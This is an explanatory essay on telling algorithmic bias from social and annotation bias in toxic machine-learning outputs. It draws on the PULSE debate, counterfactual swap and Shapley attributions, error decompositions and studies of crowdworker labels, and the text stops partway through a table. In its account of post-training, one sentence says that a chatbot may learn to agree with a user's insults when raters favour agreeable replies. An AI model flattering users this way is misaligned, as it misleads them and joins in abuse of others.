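# Telling algorithmic bias from social bias in the toxic outputs of machine-learning systems

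## Three possible sources of a toxic output: data, labels and algorithm

A toxic output of a machine-learning system is a text, an image or a label that demeans, stereotypes or threatens people, or that wrongly marks their speech as offensive. The cause may lie in the data the system learned from, in the labels that people or other models attached to that data, or in the learning algorithm. Identifying the source matters because it affects whether the fix is to collect new data, relabel existing data or change the algorithm. Researchers often disagree about the source.

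One such disagreement took place on Twitter in June 2020. Researchers at Duke University had built PULSE, a program that turns a blurred photo of a face into a sharp one. Because the blurred photo lacks the necessary detail, PULSE uses StyleGAN, an image generator from the chipmaker Nvidia, to generate a new face that would look the same as the input at low resolution. On 20 June a Twitter user posted a result in which PULSE had turned a pixelated but easily recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. PULSE also made the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez look white, as The Verge reported in *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020). The Obama picture is mild for a toxic output because it contains no slur or threat, but whitening people's faces does treat them as if they did not count.

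The next day Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, offered an explanation, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He wrote that StyleGAN had learned from a collection of mainly white faces, and that the exact same system trained on a data set from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." She pointed him to a tutorial in which, according to VentureBeat, she had argued that fairness is a matter of society as well as of data sets and mathematics. In another reply, collected by The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, El Mahdi El Mhamdi considered how changing the algorithm could change the output even if the data stayed the same. If a system were trained on the whole American population with a loss function that favours the average, he wrote, almost everyone would look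 white, but with one that favours the median, more people might look black. Neither his tweet nor LeCun's reported an experiment.

By 22 June LeCun had written that he never meant data was the *only* cause. He listed five causes: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective function and how people deploy the system. He still held that PULSE's bias clearly came from the data, and that data is the main source of bias in modern systems because they learn their own features from raw input. Maxim Raginsky, another researcher in the thread, called this a bold assertion that needs proof.

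So the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. They left open how much each source contributes to a particular pattern, and what evidence could settle it. The difficulty already appears in LeCun's first tweet, which said that the training pictures were "mainly" of white people, yet the system made "everyone" look white. Something must have turned a majority in the data into uniformity in the output. PULSE's makers wrote that the bias was "likely inherited from the dataset" but allowed for other factors, and the artist Mario Klingemann got more varied faces from the same StyleGAN model by searching it differently.

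### From raw data to a scored output

A company building a chatbot and a filter that hides abusive comments might start by collecting text, mostly from the web. That text contains the prejudices of the people who wrote it. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) describes a simple way to measure one kind of skew, which is to divide the number of times "cooking" occurs with "woman" by the total number of times it occurs with "woman" and with "man". A result above one half means that the data associates cooking more with women than with men. Most learning methods depend on such correlations, so the chatbot may default to treating a person in a kitchen as a woman.

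The filter also needs labels. People, often paid by the task on a crowdwork site, read comments and mark each one as offensive or not. Their prejudices affect the labels, and boredom and distraction lead some annotators to pick inaccurate ones, according to *Blind Spots and Biases* (2024). Annotators may also lack context. Fortune (2019) described a small experiment in which annotators who knew that African Americans had written a set of tweets were significantly less likely to mark certain phrases as offensive. Without that knowledge, annotators can label harmless speech as abuse, and the filter will learn to hide it. This has happened with African American English, a rule-governed variety of English. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (2021) cites two studies from 2019 in which classifiers trained on common abusive-language data sets were more likely to flag tweets with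 features of the dialect.

During training, the computer adjusts the model's numerical weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. A common choice is $L(f)=\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2$, where $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ its label and $f(x_i)$ the model's prediction. Every example counts equally in this sum, so if comments in some dialect make up 2% of the data, a filter can get every one of them wrong and still be right 98% of the time. This can happen even when the data and labels are faultless, because the filter's designers chose to minimize total error.

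The chatbot first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, developers then adjust it with instructions, human or machine preferences, and graded tasks. If the raters who supply the preferences favor replies that agree with the user, the chatbot may learn to agree with a user's insults.

A language model produces a list of probabilities for the next word, and a separate rule picks a word from the list. If the model gives "she" a probability of 60% and "he" 40% after a sentence about a nurse, a rule that always takes the most likely word will pick "she" every time. Finally, to measure how toxic its chatbot is, the company runs the replies through a toxicity scorer, a classifier or language model that rates text. If the scorer is the company's own filter, which raises false alarms about African American English, a chatbot that writes harmlessly in that dialect will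 look toxic because of errors in the measurement.

Researchers have classified the sources of bias in several ways. Dirk Hovy told LeCun in the 2020 thread that he and his colleagues had just published a study of the common sources of bias in language processing, and that data was only one of them. That study, *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (2019), lists four. Hovy and Shrimai Prabhumoye later identified five, which *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) summarises. Harini Suresh and John Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) traces the sources through to a system's use.

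| Scheme | Data | Labels | Algorithm | Outside all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* | Unrepresentative samples; the way words are represented | Label bias | Overamplification by the fitting method | None |
| Hovy and Prabhumoye | Data selection; input representations | Annotation | Models | Research design |
| *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* | Historical bias; representation bias | Measurement bias, which also covers features | Aggregation: one model for populations that differ | Evaluation; deployment |
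| LeCun's list | Data; features | Not listed separately | Architecture; objective function | Deployment |

These sources sometimes overlap. LeCun himself noted that a system that uses features from someone else's trained model also inherits that model's biases. The second system's data is then partly a product of the first system's algorithm.

*On the Origins of Bias in NLP* (2023) goes further and argues that every technical source in such lists has social roots. It draws on the "Jim Code", the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's term for discrimination built into technology that looks neutral. Research on language processing leans heavily towards English, for example, and Hovy and Prabhumoye had already asked whether the field would have concentrated on the n-gram, a short run of consecutive words, if English had not been its default language. On this view, even the choice of method has a social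 history. That seems right as history, but it explains why designers chose an algorithm, not whether a different one would have produced less toxic output from the same data. An experiment can address that second question.

### What people mean by "bias" and by "algorithm"

Part of the 2020 quarrel was over the meaning of "bias". Charles Isbell, one of the researchers who replied to LeCun, objected that learning algorithms surely have inductive biases beyond whatever is in the data. LeCun answered that he had not meant that kind of bias. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favour some patterns over others, such as straight lines over wiggly ones. Every learner needs it because, as Hellström, Dignum and Bensch explain, infinitely many functions fit any data set perfectly, and most of them only memorise it and fail on new cases.

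Statisticians also use "bias" in senses that carry no blame. Catherine Stinson, a philosopher and computer scientist, gives two examples in *Fuck the Algorithm* (2022). Selection bias arises when members of a population do not have equal chances of being sampled, as when someone pins a survey's signup sheet so high that mostly tall people sign it. Estimator bias is the gap between a value in the sample and the value in the population. If the average height is 210 cm in the sample and 170 cm in the population, the bias is 40 cm. Morally objectionable bias, by contrast, is unfair discrimination.

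Either kind of bias can occur without the other. Many image collections show objects only in the centre of the frame, which is a statistical bias but treats nobody unfairly. Conversely, The Verge pointed out that a set of faces that accurately reflected the population of the United Kingdom would be mostly white, and that a system trained on it would do worse on everyone else. The system would be unfair to some of the people who have to use it, even though the sample was statistically sound.

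Social bias is prejudice or inequality that exists in society before anyone builds a model and that enters the model through its data. Suresh and Guttag's similar concept, historical bias, can arise even from perfectly measured and sampled data if a model ought not to reproduce the world the data describe. Annotation bias is systematic error or one-sidedness in the labels that people or models attach to examples.

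"Algorithmic bias" can mean any unfair result of a computer system, whatever the cause, and hardly anyone denies that this exists. It can also mean, more narrowly, the part of a harmful pattern that would change if the learning or output procedure changed while the data and labels stayed the same. LeCun's critics were arguing that this narrower kind exists, and El Mhamdi's swap of loss functions is the right sort of test for it.

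"Algorithm" also has narrower and broader meanings. Stinson notes that some people take it to mean only a piece of mathematics, which makes talk of bias sound absurd, while others mean an entire automated system in its social setting, such as a police force's use of face recognition. Stinson chooses a definition in between, a set of rules for a specific task, because the same rules can be harmless for one purpose and discriminatory for another. Stinson's earlier *Algorithms are not neutral* (2021) uses the example of collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users liked and is known to favour items that are already popular. The procedure itself causes that skew, so neither clean data nor good intentions would remove it.

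### Where a bias sits and who answers for it

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed the best-known division of biases by origin in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They define a computer system as biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. A systematic error with no unfair outcome therefore does not count, and neither does a one-off injustice. The definition does not mention intent.

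*Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) illustrates three types of bias with cases from the period. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that usually predate the system. For instance, software designers sometimes unknowingly made programs that suited boys and men better than girls and women. Technical bias comes from solving design problems, including how to put human concepts into a form that a computer can handle. In one punch-card voting system, the interface and lengthy written directions led less educated voters to spoil their ballots. Emergent bias appears only in use, often after the users or their culture have changed. For example, an educational game that rewards competition puts pupils from a cooperative culture at a disadvantage. A toxicity scorer could acquire emergent bias if a community reclaimed a slur after the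 scorer was trained.

Stinson objects that some cases fit all three types. Street Bump was a smartphone app that detected bumps during car rides and reported their location, so that a city could decide where to repair its roads. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones and so sent in more reports. Stinson concludes that it is hard to say which type of bias this was. It could be preexisting, because the inequality was there before the app; technical, because the app needed hardware found only in certain phones; or emergent, because the designers had expected users with different means.

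Stinson thinks common ways of sorting bias confuse where in the system the bias is with who, if anyone, is responsible for it. The newer practice of sorting cases into biased data, biased people and biased algorithms has the same fault, since "people" concerns responsibility and the other two concern location. Street Bump is easier to analyze when the two questions are separated. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch class it simply as sampling bias, which places the bias in data collection but leaves open whether the designers should have foreseen the problem.

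Stinson borrows a distinction about responsibility from the philosopher Heather Douglas. A person who knowingly creates an unreasonable risk is reckless, and a person who fails to notice a risk they ought to have noticed is negligent. Sometimes no individual is to blame, as when face collections lack Black and female faces because computer science departments lack diversity. Seen this way, some of the people arguing over PULSE were addressing different questions. LeCun's tweet was about where the fault lay. Deborah Raji, a researcher on AI accountability, told The Verge that the negligence of not testing the tool on people of colour was "astounding", and that criticism would apply whether the fault lay in StyleGAN's training pictures or in PULSE's search. Similarly, a wrong mark on a tweet is a fault in the labels, but the person to blame may be whoever designed the labelling task and left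 out the context.

The source of a bias can be hard to locate, even in a system far simpler than a neural network. School boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order for the 2020/2021 school year. The boards hired teachers late, and the classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait. Pupils whose last names began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks after the rest. The first letter of a last name can be a proxy for race. In Stinson's figures from the 2000 US census, 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a last name beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people.

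Nothing was wrong with the data. The names were correct, and "fixing" them would have meant forcing new names on people, which Stinson calls a human rights violation. A lottery would have removed the link with ethnicity without changing any names, so in the narrow sense the bias was algorithmic. Yet alphabetical order did no harm in a university exam that Stinson once supervised. All but one of the roughly 80 students with Z names were Asian, and they sat together in a separate hall, but their desks and lighting were as good as everyone else's.

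The harm in Toronto occurred only because the sorting rule, the uneven spread of names and the shortage of teachers were all present, so changing any one of them would have prevented it. Kareem Carr made a similar point in the PULSE thread when he said that developers could reduce racial bias by adjusting either the algorithm or the data. If either change works, the success of one does not show that the bias came from the part that was changed.

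## What it means to say that one source caused the pattern

Anyone who blames the data for a harmful pattern is making a claim about what would have happened with different data. A swap can test such a claim: change one source, hold the others fixed, and measure how far the harmful gap moves. Let $g(d,l,a)$ be the gap between two groups when a developer combines data $d$, labels $l$ and learning algorithm $a$. It might be the difference, in percentage points, between how often a chatbot is hostile about one group and how often it is hostile about another. The contribution of the data is then

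$$g(d,l,a)-g(d',l,a),$$

where $d'$ is a replacement data set. Swapping $l$ or $a$ instead gives the contribution of the labels or of the algorithm.

In the PULSE dispute, LeCun imagined swapping $d$, and El Mhamdi imagined swapping $a$. Stinson describes researchers who made El Mhamdi's kind of swap. The k-means algorithm sorts points into $k$ clusters by placing $k$ centres to minimise the total distance from the points to their centres. If $k$ is 2 and the data consist of a large, spread-out group and a small group some way off, the algorithm puts both centres inside the large group and treats the small group as outliers. The researchers kept the same points and made a simple change to the objective, which gave each group its own centre.

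Under this definition, the experimenter must choose the replacement and decide how to set the other sources during the swap. The answer can depend heavily on both choices.

### Two corpora and two output rules

An invented chatbot completes sentences about two groups, A and B, and every continuation is either hostile or harmless. In the corpus its developer collected, 60% of the continuations about A are hostile, compared with 40% of those about B. In a second, balanced corpus, the figure is 45% for both groups. We assume that the model learns these proportions exactly. Its output rule is either to sample, which produces hostile continuations at the learned rates, or to always choose the more likely kind.

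| Output rule | Skewed corpus | Balanced corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Sample in proportion | A 60%, B 40%: gap 20 | A 45%, B 45%: gap 0 |
| Always pick the likelier kind | A 100%, B 0%: gap 100 | A 0%, B 0%: gap 0 |

Suppose the developer used the skewed corpus and the likelier-kind rule, which together produce a gap of 100 points. Balancing the corpus removes all 100 points, while keeping the skewed corpus and switching to sampling removes 80. By the swap definition, the data contributed 100 points and the algorithm 80, a total of 180 for a gap of 100. The total exceeds the gap because 80 of the points exist only when the skewed corpus and the likelier-kind rule occur together. Either swap removes those 80 points, so adding the two results counts them twice.

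Both sides of the PULSE dispute could be right in this way. Someone in LeCun's position can truthfully say that balanced data would have closed the gap under either rule, and someone in El Mhamdi's position can truthfully say that a different algorithm would have closed most of it with the same data. These claims conflict only if "the data caused it" means that the algorithm did not.

The example also shows that an output rule's effect depends on the corpus. If the corpus had been hostile about A 40% of the time and about B 20% of the time, the likelier-kind rule would have produced no hostility, and sampling would have produced the 20-point gap. The overall rate of insults is also worth measuring. On the balanced corpus, neither rule produces a gap, but sampling produces insults about both groups 45% of the time and the likelier-kind rule never does. That difference matters a great deal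 to someone worried about insults as such.

PULSE itself behaved rather like the likelier-kind rule. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, explain why with cats and dogs. Say that 80% of the animals are dogs, and that the blurred pictures are so poor that none is more than twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given picture shows a dog is at least

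$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.2\times 2}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

If the training pictures mainly show dogs, a program built to be right as often as possible will draw a dog every time. This is one way a majority in the training pictures can become all of the output.

They trained StyleGAN2, a later version of the generator behind PULSE, on 20% cats and 80% dogs, and blurred test pictures of 125 cats and 500 dogs down to 8 by 8 pixels. PULSE turned 101 of the cats into dogs and 10 of the dogs into cats. Posterior sampling, which draws a reconstruction at random in proportion to its probability given the blurred picture, got 70 cats and 59 dogs wrong. When they trained on 80% cats instead and tested on 500 cats and 125 dogs, PULSE got 1 cat and 123 dogs wrong. So changing the data reversed which animal PULSE got wrong more often, while changing the algorithm made the numbers of the two kinds of mistake similar.

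Jalal and colleagues also show reconstructions of Obama's face that keep his features better than PULSE's did. This comparison is weaker evidence about the algorithm, because for faces they changed both the image generator and the method of searching it.

### Dividing the gap into shares

Making the swaps one after the other gives shares that add up. In the chatbot example, balancing the corpus first removes 100 points, and changing the output rule then removes none. Changing the rule first removes 80 points, and balancing the corpus then removes the last 20. Either order accounts for the full 100 points, but each source's share depends heavily on which swap comes first.

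| Order of the swaps | Data | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Data first | 100 | 0 |
| Algorithm first | 20 | 80 |
| Average | 60 | 40 |

The average over all orders is the Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 game theory paper on how to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. The 60 and 40 also have a simpler explanation. The skewed corpus alone produces 20 points, since they appear even with sampling, while the likelier-kind rule alone produces none. The remaining 80 require both, and the Shapley value splits them equally, so the data gets $20+40=60$ points and the algorithm gets $0+40=40$.

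Statisticians use the same device to explain why an average changed between two samples. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) points out that the shares add up to the whole change, and *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) averages over orders to avoid the arbitrariness of picking one. The method takes a lot of computation, though, because data, labels and algorithm can come in six orders and eight combinations, and each additional source doubles the number of combinations.

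Shares can also be negative. In *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a 2015 US survey in which women earned an average of $7.91 an hour less than men. Education had a negative share because the women were slightly more educated, which narrowed the gap. Differences in occupation widened it by slightly more than education narrowed it. Most of the gap was a difference in pay between men and women with the same education and occupation. The researchers did not call this remainder discrimination, because it could also reflect factors missing from the data, such as years of work experience. The same caution applies to subtracting the effect of the data from a model's behaviour and calling the remainder algorithmic bias.

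Some researchers prefer to remove the sources in one fixed order. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company whose past managers hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male ones. A model learns these probabilities correctly, and the company hires everyone whose probability is at least one half, so it hires every man and no women. Plecko and Bareinboim assign 2 points of the resulting 100-point gap to the past outcomes and 98 to the threshold, which amounts to removing the threshold first. Equalising the past hiring rates first, at any common value, would remove the whole gap and so assign all 100 points to the past outcomes. Averaging the two orders gives the past outcomes 51 points and the threshold 49.

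Their order is reasonable because they want to know how much inequality a company inherits and how much it adds by automating. A regulator might tolerate the inherited part and forbid the addition. But "98% of the disparity comes from the threshold" is an answer only to that question, and it doesn't show that the hiring record hardly mattered.

Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Who's responsible?*, tackled the division of credit between algorithm and data directly, and a 2021 revision of their paper opens with the PULSE dispute. They treat each of the $n$ training examples as a player and add the designer of algorithm $A$ as one more. The designer's share, measured against a benchmark algorithm $B$, is

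$$\varphi_A=\sum_{S\subseteq N}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|)!}{(n+1)!}\,\bigl[v_A(S)-v_B(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the training set and $v_A(S)$ is how well $A$ performs after training on the subset $S$. In words: pick a size between 0 and $n$ at random, pick a random subset of that size, train both algorithms on it and compare them. The share is the average difference. Yona and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that meets five conditions, among them that an algorithm identical to the benchmark earns nothing, and that the shares of data and designer add up to $A$'s performance on the full data.

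They applied it to a gender classifier that worked much better for some demographic groups than for others, and found the algorithm's design responsible for most of the disparity and the biased training data for much less. The formula does not make the swap LeCun had in mind, so this result supports his critics less than it seems to. It compares performance on subsets of the data that the developers already had, and although a subset may be better balanced than the whole, it cannot contain a face that nobody collected. The formula also gives weight to training sets that nobody would use. In another of their experiments, it gave different shares to three versions of a nearest-neighbour classifier that reached the same accuracy on all 300 training examples, because their accuracy differed on smaller sets.

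The raw swaps are more useful than any of these shares for deciding what to repair. The chatbot's developer needs to know that balancing the corpus would remove 100 points, that sampling would remove 80, and what each would cost. The Shapley figure of 60 doesn't describe any change the developer could make. Shares are for dividing credit or blame, and a 60–40 split is a convention that treats the sources symmetrically rather than a further fact about the chatbot.

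### The baseline

Choosing a balanced corpus as the replacement made parity the baseline, so any difference between A and B counted as something to explain. Other baselines are possible. Suppose that in everything people write about the two groups, 55% of the statements about A and 45% of those about B are hostile, so that the developer's corpus exaggerates a real difference in how people talk. The natural replacement is then a faithful corpus with those rates. With sampling, the gap falls from 20 percentage points to 10. With the likelier-kind rule, the gap does not change, because 55% is still more than half and 45% is still less, so the chatbot still insults A every time and never insults B.

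| Baseline | Replacement corpus (A, B) | Excess gap | Data's share | Algorithm's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 45%, 45% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Rate in the world | 55%, 45% | 90 | 5 | 85 |
| Rate in the corpus | 60%, 40% | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Every row has the same chatbot, corpus, output rule and method of averaging, but as the baseline changes, the data goes from being the main source to contributing nothing. The data must contribute nothing when the baseline is the corpus rate, because the corpus is then replaced with itself. Studies of bias amplification use that baseline because they measure what a model adds to its data, so they can find no amplification even if the corpus is full of prejudice.

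Jalal and colleagues' experiment with cats and dogs shows the same thing with real counts. If the baseline is proportional representation and 20% of the animals are cats, 20% of the reconstructions should be cats. PULSE produced 5% cats and posterior sampling produced 18%, so changing the algorithm removed nearly all of the shortfall. If the baseline is equal error rates, changing the algorithm removed less than half of the gap. PULSE got 81% of cats and 2% of dogs wrong, a gap of 79 points, while posterior sampling got 56% and 12% wrong, a gap of 44 points.

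Jalal and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve both proportional representation and equal error rates when one group is a majority and the blurred pictures do not distinguish it perfectly from the rest. The choice of groups also matters, because if the pictures do not perfectly separate South Asian from East Asian faces, no algorithm can equalise error rates both between white and Asian people and between white, South Asian and East Asian people.

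The right baseline depends on what the output is for. The real-world rate is a sensible standard for a system that answers a factual question about how many surgeons are women. It is a poor standard for hostility, since a chatbot shouldn't insult a group just because people do. Even for surgeons, the real-world rate has limits. In *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*, Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2021) start from a common definition of bias as "skew that produces a type of harm", and they list erasure, a failure to represent a group adequately, among the harms. They write that there may be fewer female than male surgeons in the United States, but female surgeons exist. A system that always describes a surgeon as a man erases them, even if "man" is the likelier guess.

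*Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) includes a value judgement in its definition of bias. It calls a direct causal link a bias only if people consider it unjustified. For example, people may or may not consider it justified for an insurer to use postcodes to decide whom to insure. Even if they do, racial bias in where people live will still produce a racial disparity in who gets insurance. Two people could therefore agree on every causal link and number but disagree about where the bias is.

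### Noise, bias and variance in a classifier's errors

For a classifier, such as the filter that hides abusive comments, there is another way to break up a gap, which looks at why the classifier makes more mistakes about one group than about another. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, adapted a standard result from statistics. Let $\bar\gamma_a$ be the expected error rate for group $a$, averaged over the training sets that the developer might have happened to draw. Then

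$$\bar\gamma_a=\bar N_a+\bar B_a+\bar V_a$$

and the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

$$\bar\Gamma=\bigl|(\bar N_0-\bar N_1)+(\bar B_0-\bar B_1)+(\bar V_0-\bar V_1)\bigr|.$$

Noise, $\bar N$, comes from the errors that even the best possible predictor would make with the information available. Bias, $\bar B$, is meant in the statistical sense and implies no blame. It measures how far the majority vote of classifiers trained on many different samples would depart from the best possible prediction. Variance, $\bar V$, measures how much the individual classifiers differ from that vote. When the model makes yes-or-no predictions, differing from the vote counts as a benefit wherever the vote is wrong. Since the differences in these terms can have opposite signs, error rates may be equal despite a large difference in noise and an equally large one in variance.

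| Term that differs between groups | Likely reason | Remedy | How it might arise in the abuse filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The available information predicts less well for one group | Measure something more | The filter sees a comment without the conversation around it |
| Bias | The type of model is too rigid to fit both groups | Use a more flexible model | The filter gives each word one fixed score, but the word's meaning differs between dialects |
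| Variance | Few examples of one group, combined with a flexible model | Collect more examples | The corpus has only a few hundred comments in the dialect |

Not every term can be attributed to the data alone or the algorithm alone. High variance in a small group requires both too few examples and a model flexible enough to fit their quirks, so a developer could reduce it by collecting more examples or using a less flexible model. Noise depends on what the developer recorded. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between the groups, closing the gap requires either extra information or deliberately worse predictions for some people.

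The researchers tried the method on existing data sets and found that different data sets needed different remedies. In a set of 13,244 book reviews, only 18% were of books by women, and a model that predicted the star rating from the text had a mean squared error of 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. When the researchers added reviews of women's books and kept the number of reviews of men's books fixed, the error for women's books fell far below the error for men's, so more data of the same kind was enough. For cancer patients in intensive care, a model that predicted deaths from clinical notes had error rates from 12% to 30%, depending on the patient's ethnic group. More notes seemed unlikely to help, so the researchers recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

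Income prediction fell in between. A model wrongly predicted that 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men earned less than $50,000 a year. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in these error rates by 40%, but the researchers estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data.

These diagnoses depend on estimates of variance, noise and bias. A developer can measure variance by retraining on different samples, but noise and bias are hard to estimate because both are relative to the best possible predictor, which, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes, is typically not available. Comparing two models on the same task is easier, because the noise cancels out. Even if errors in measuring the inputs are equally large for everyone, they flatten the relationship that a regression learns, and *Feature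 Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that predictions then tend to be worse for a group whose average is far from the population's.

The more serious limitation is that the decomposition treats the labels as correct. Suppose 10 in every 100 comments are offensive, both in African American English and in other varieties. Annotators label the other varieties correctly, but in African American English they mark 20 harmless comments as offensive along with the 10 that are. A filter that learns to reproduce these labels perfectly will flag 30% of the comments in African American English and 10% in the other varieties. Its measured error rate is zero for both groups, so the noise, bias, variance and gap between groups are also zero. Yet it wrongly flags 20 of every 90 harmless comments in African American English, or 22%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and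 exclude historical bias in labels from the scope of their work.

The same limitation applies to a model that generates text. If a model learns to predict the next word in a corpus of hostile text, the best possible predictor will also produce hostile text. A chatbot that matched the corpus exactly would have no statistical bias and no variance, whatever it wrote about people.

### A biased record or a real difference

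Analyzing the labels more carefully would not reveal whether the annotators were mistaken. Annotators marked 30% of comments in one language variety as offensive and 10% in the others. They could have produced this difference by wrongly marking 20 harmless comments in every 100 from that variety. They could also have been perfectly accurate, if speakers of that variety really did write offensive comments three times as often. Or there could have been a true difference of 10 points and another 10 points of error. The observed difference is the sum of a real difference and a distortion, and the labels alone cannot show how large each one is. Labeling ten times as many comments by the same process would measure the sum more precisely but still not separate the two.

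Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) generalize this in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* by distinguishing three spaces. The construct space contains the qualities a decision ought to depend on, such as an applicant's perseverance or the offensiveness of a comment, which nobody can inspect directly. The observed space contains the measurements that stand in for those qualities, such as a questionnaire score or an annotator's label. The decision space contains the outcomes. An algorithm can only map observations to decisions, but they define fairness as giving similar decisions to people who are close together in the construct space, so fairness depends on the whole path from construct to decision.

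Whether an algorithm achieves that depends on what happened in the step before it, so anyone judging the algorithm has to assume something about that step. Friedler and colleagues identify two common assumptions.

- "What you see is what you get" holds that the observations are faithful: the distance between any two people is nearly the same in the observed space as in the construct space.
- "We're all equal" holds that groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space, so that any sizeable difference between them in the observations comes from the way someone took the measurements.

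Someone who defends the filter as a mirror of how people write adds the assumption that what you see is what you get, while someone who concludes from the same 30% and 10% that the labels are biased adds the assumption that we're all equal. The swap definition still depends on this choice of assumption, because an experimenter can measure what the labels contributed only by replacing them with correct ones. Under the first assumption, the existing labels are already correct, so they contributed nothing. Under the second, correct labels would have the same rate in both groups, so the existing labels contributed the full 20 points.

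The assumptions also call for different remedies, each of which does harm if the other assumption is true. If the observations are accurate, the fair approach is to treat similar records alike. Forcing equal outcomes on groups that really differ would then give some members of the better-qualified group worse decisions than less qualified people in the other. If the measurements distort one group more than another, treating similar records alike carries the distortion into the decisions, and no algorithm can guarantee fairness to individuals. But if the groups really are equal, an algorithm can avoid discriminating between them by equalising their outcomes.

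Friedler and colleagues allow for a second reading of "we're all equal". A college might accept that applicants from poor neighbourhoods have learned less by the age of 18 and still decide to treat the groups as equal, because applicants do not control the quality of their neighbourhood's schools. The mathematics is the same, but the assumption is now a moral decision, and evidence about test scores could not refute it. The two readings are easy to confuse. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems* (2025), which builds on this framework, takes the true criteria for a decision to be gender-neutral because gender "is not (should not be)" an aptitude. This phrase combines a factual claim with a normative one, and the two need separate arguments.

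Where the question is factual, evidence from outside the record can help. The annotators in Fortune's example marked fewer phrases as offensive once they knew who had written the tweets. The tweets were the same, so the difference came from how they were labeled, which counts against taking the original labels at face value. This does not prove that the second set of labels is correct, since the annotators may then have been too lenient. But the question is now about particular comments rather than a general belief about groups, and people who know the dialect and can see the conversation can answer it.

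## Biased labels and the toxicity scores built on them

Most toxicity labels come from crowdworkers who see each comment by itself and answer a question about it. In the Wikipedia Detox project, ten workers rated each comment on a five-step scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy contribution". The question described a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that might make the rater leave the discussion. Developers usually average such ratings into one label per comment and train a toxicity scorer on these labels. Companies and researchers use its scores to hide people's comments, remove texts from the training data of language models, and grade what language models write. If the raters misjudged some kind of text, their mistake affects all three uses.

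Researchers look for annotation bias by giving raters more context, having different people rate the same texts, or comparing the labels of texts that differ only in one respect, such as dialect.

### What the raters know

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment that Fortune described, in which annotators became more lenient once they knew who had written a tweet. The paper first examines two collections of tweets that many developers used to train hate speech classifiers. One held about 25,000 tweets that workers had sorted into hate speech, offensive or neither, and the other held 100,000 tweets labelled hateful, abusive, spam or none. A program estimated from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the first collection (r = 0.42) and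 with "abusive" in the second (r = 0.35).

The correlation could come from harsh labels or from harsh tweets, especially since the tweets in the first collection came from a Twitter search for terms in a database of hate speech. But Sap and colleagues also trained a classifier on each collection. Among test tweets from the first collection that the raters had not labelled offensive, the classifier called 46.3% of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. These errors were measured against the raters' labels, so they come on top of any bias in the labels. The classifier had learned to associate the dialect with the label "offensive" and applied that association to tweets that the raters had not labelled that way.

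They then ran the same classifier on a separate collection of 56 million tweets. On average, it gave the label "offensive" a probability of 38.7% for tweets in African American English and 18.5% for those in white-aligned English. Sap and colleagues interpreted this gap as bias by assuming that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, a version of the assumption that Friedler and colleagues call "we're all equal".

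The annotation experiment does not depend on that assumption. Three separate groups of workers rated the same 1,351 tweets. The control group saw only the tweet, a second group also saw its likely dialect, and a third was encouraged to think about the tweet author's likely race. When asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, the control group answered "yes" 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the group shown the dialect and 30.1% for the group given the race prompt. Workers were less likely to say that the tweets offended them personally, and only the race prompt reduced that share significantly, from 26.9% to 18.0%.

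Extra context changed roughly a quarter of the "yes" answers about whether other people would be offended, so those answers depended on what the task's designers had chosen to show. About 75% of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

### Who the raters are

*Like trainer, like bot* (2017) varied whose labels were used to train a classifier while keeping the texts and the algorithm the same. Binns, Veale and colleagues used Wikipedia comments that both men and women had rated. For each comment, they drew ten ratings by men at random, with repeats allowed, and averaged them, then did the same with women's ratings. They repeated this to make ten training sets from men's labels, ten from women's and ten from a mixture, and trained a simple classifier on each. The table gives the share of toxic comments that the classifiers caught.

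| | Tested on men's labels | Tested on women's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on men's labels | 46% | 42% |
| Trained on women's labels | 47% | 43% |

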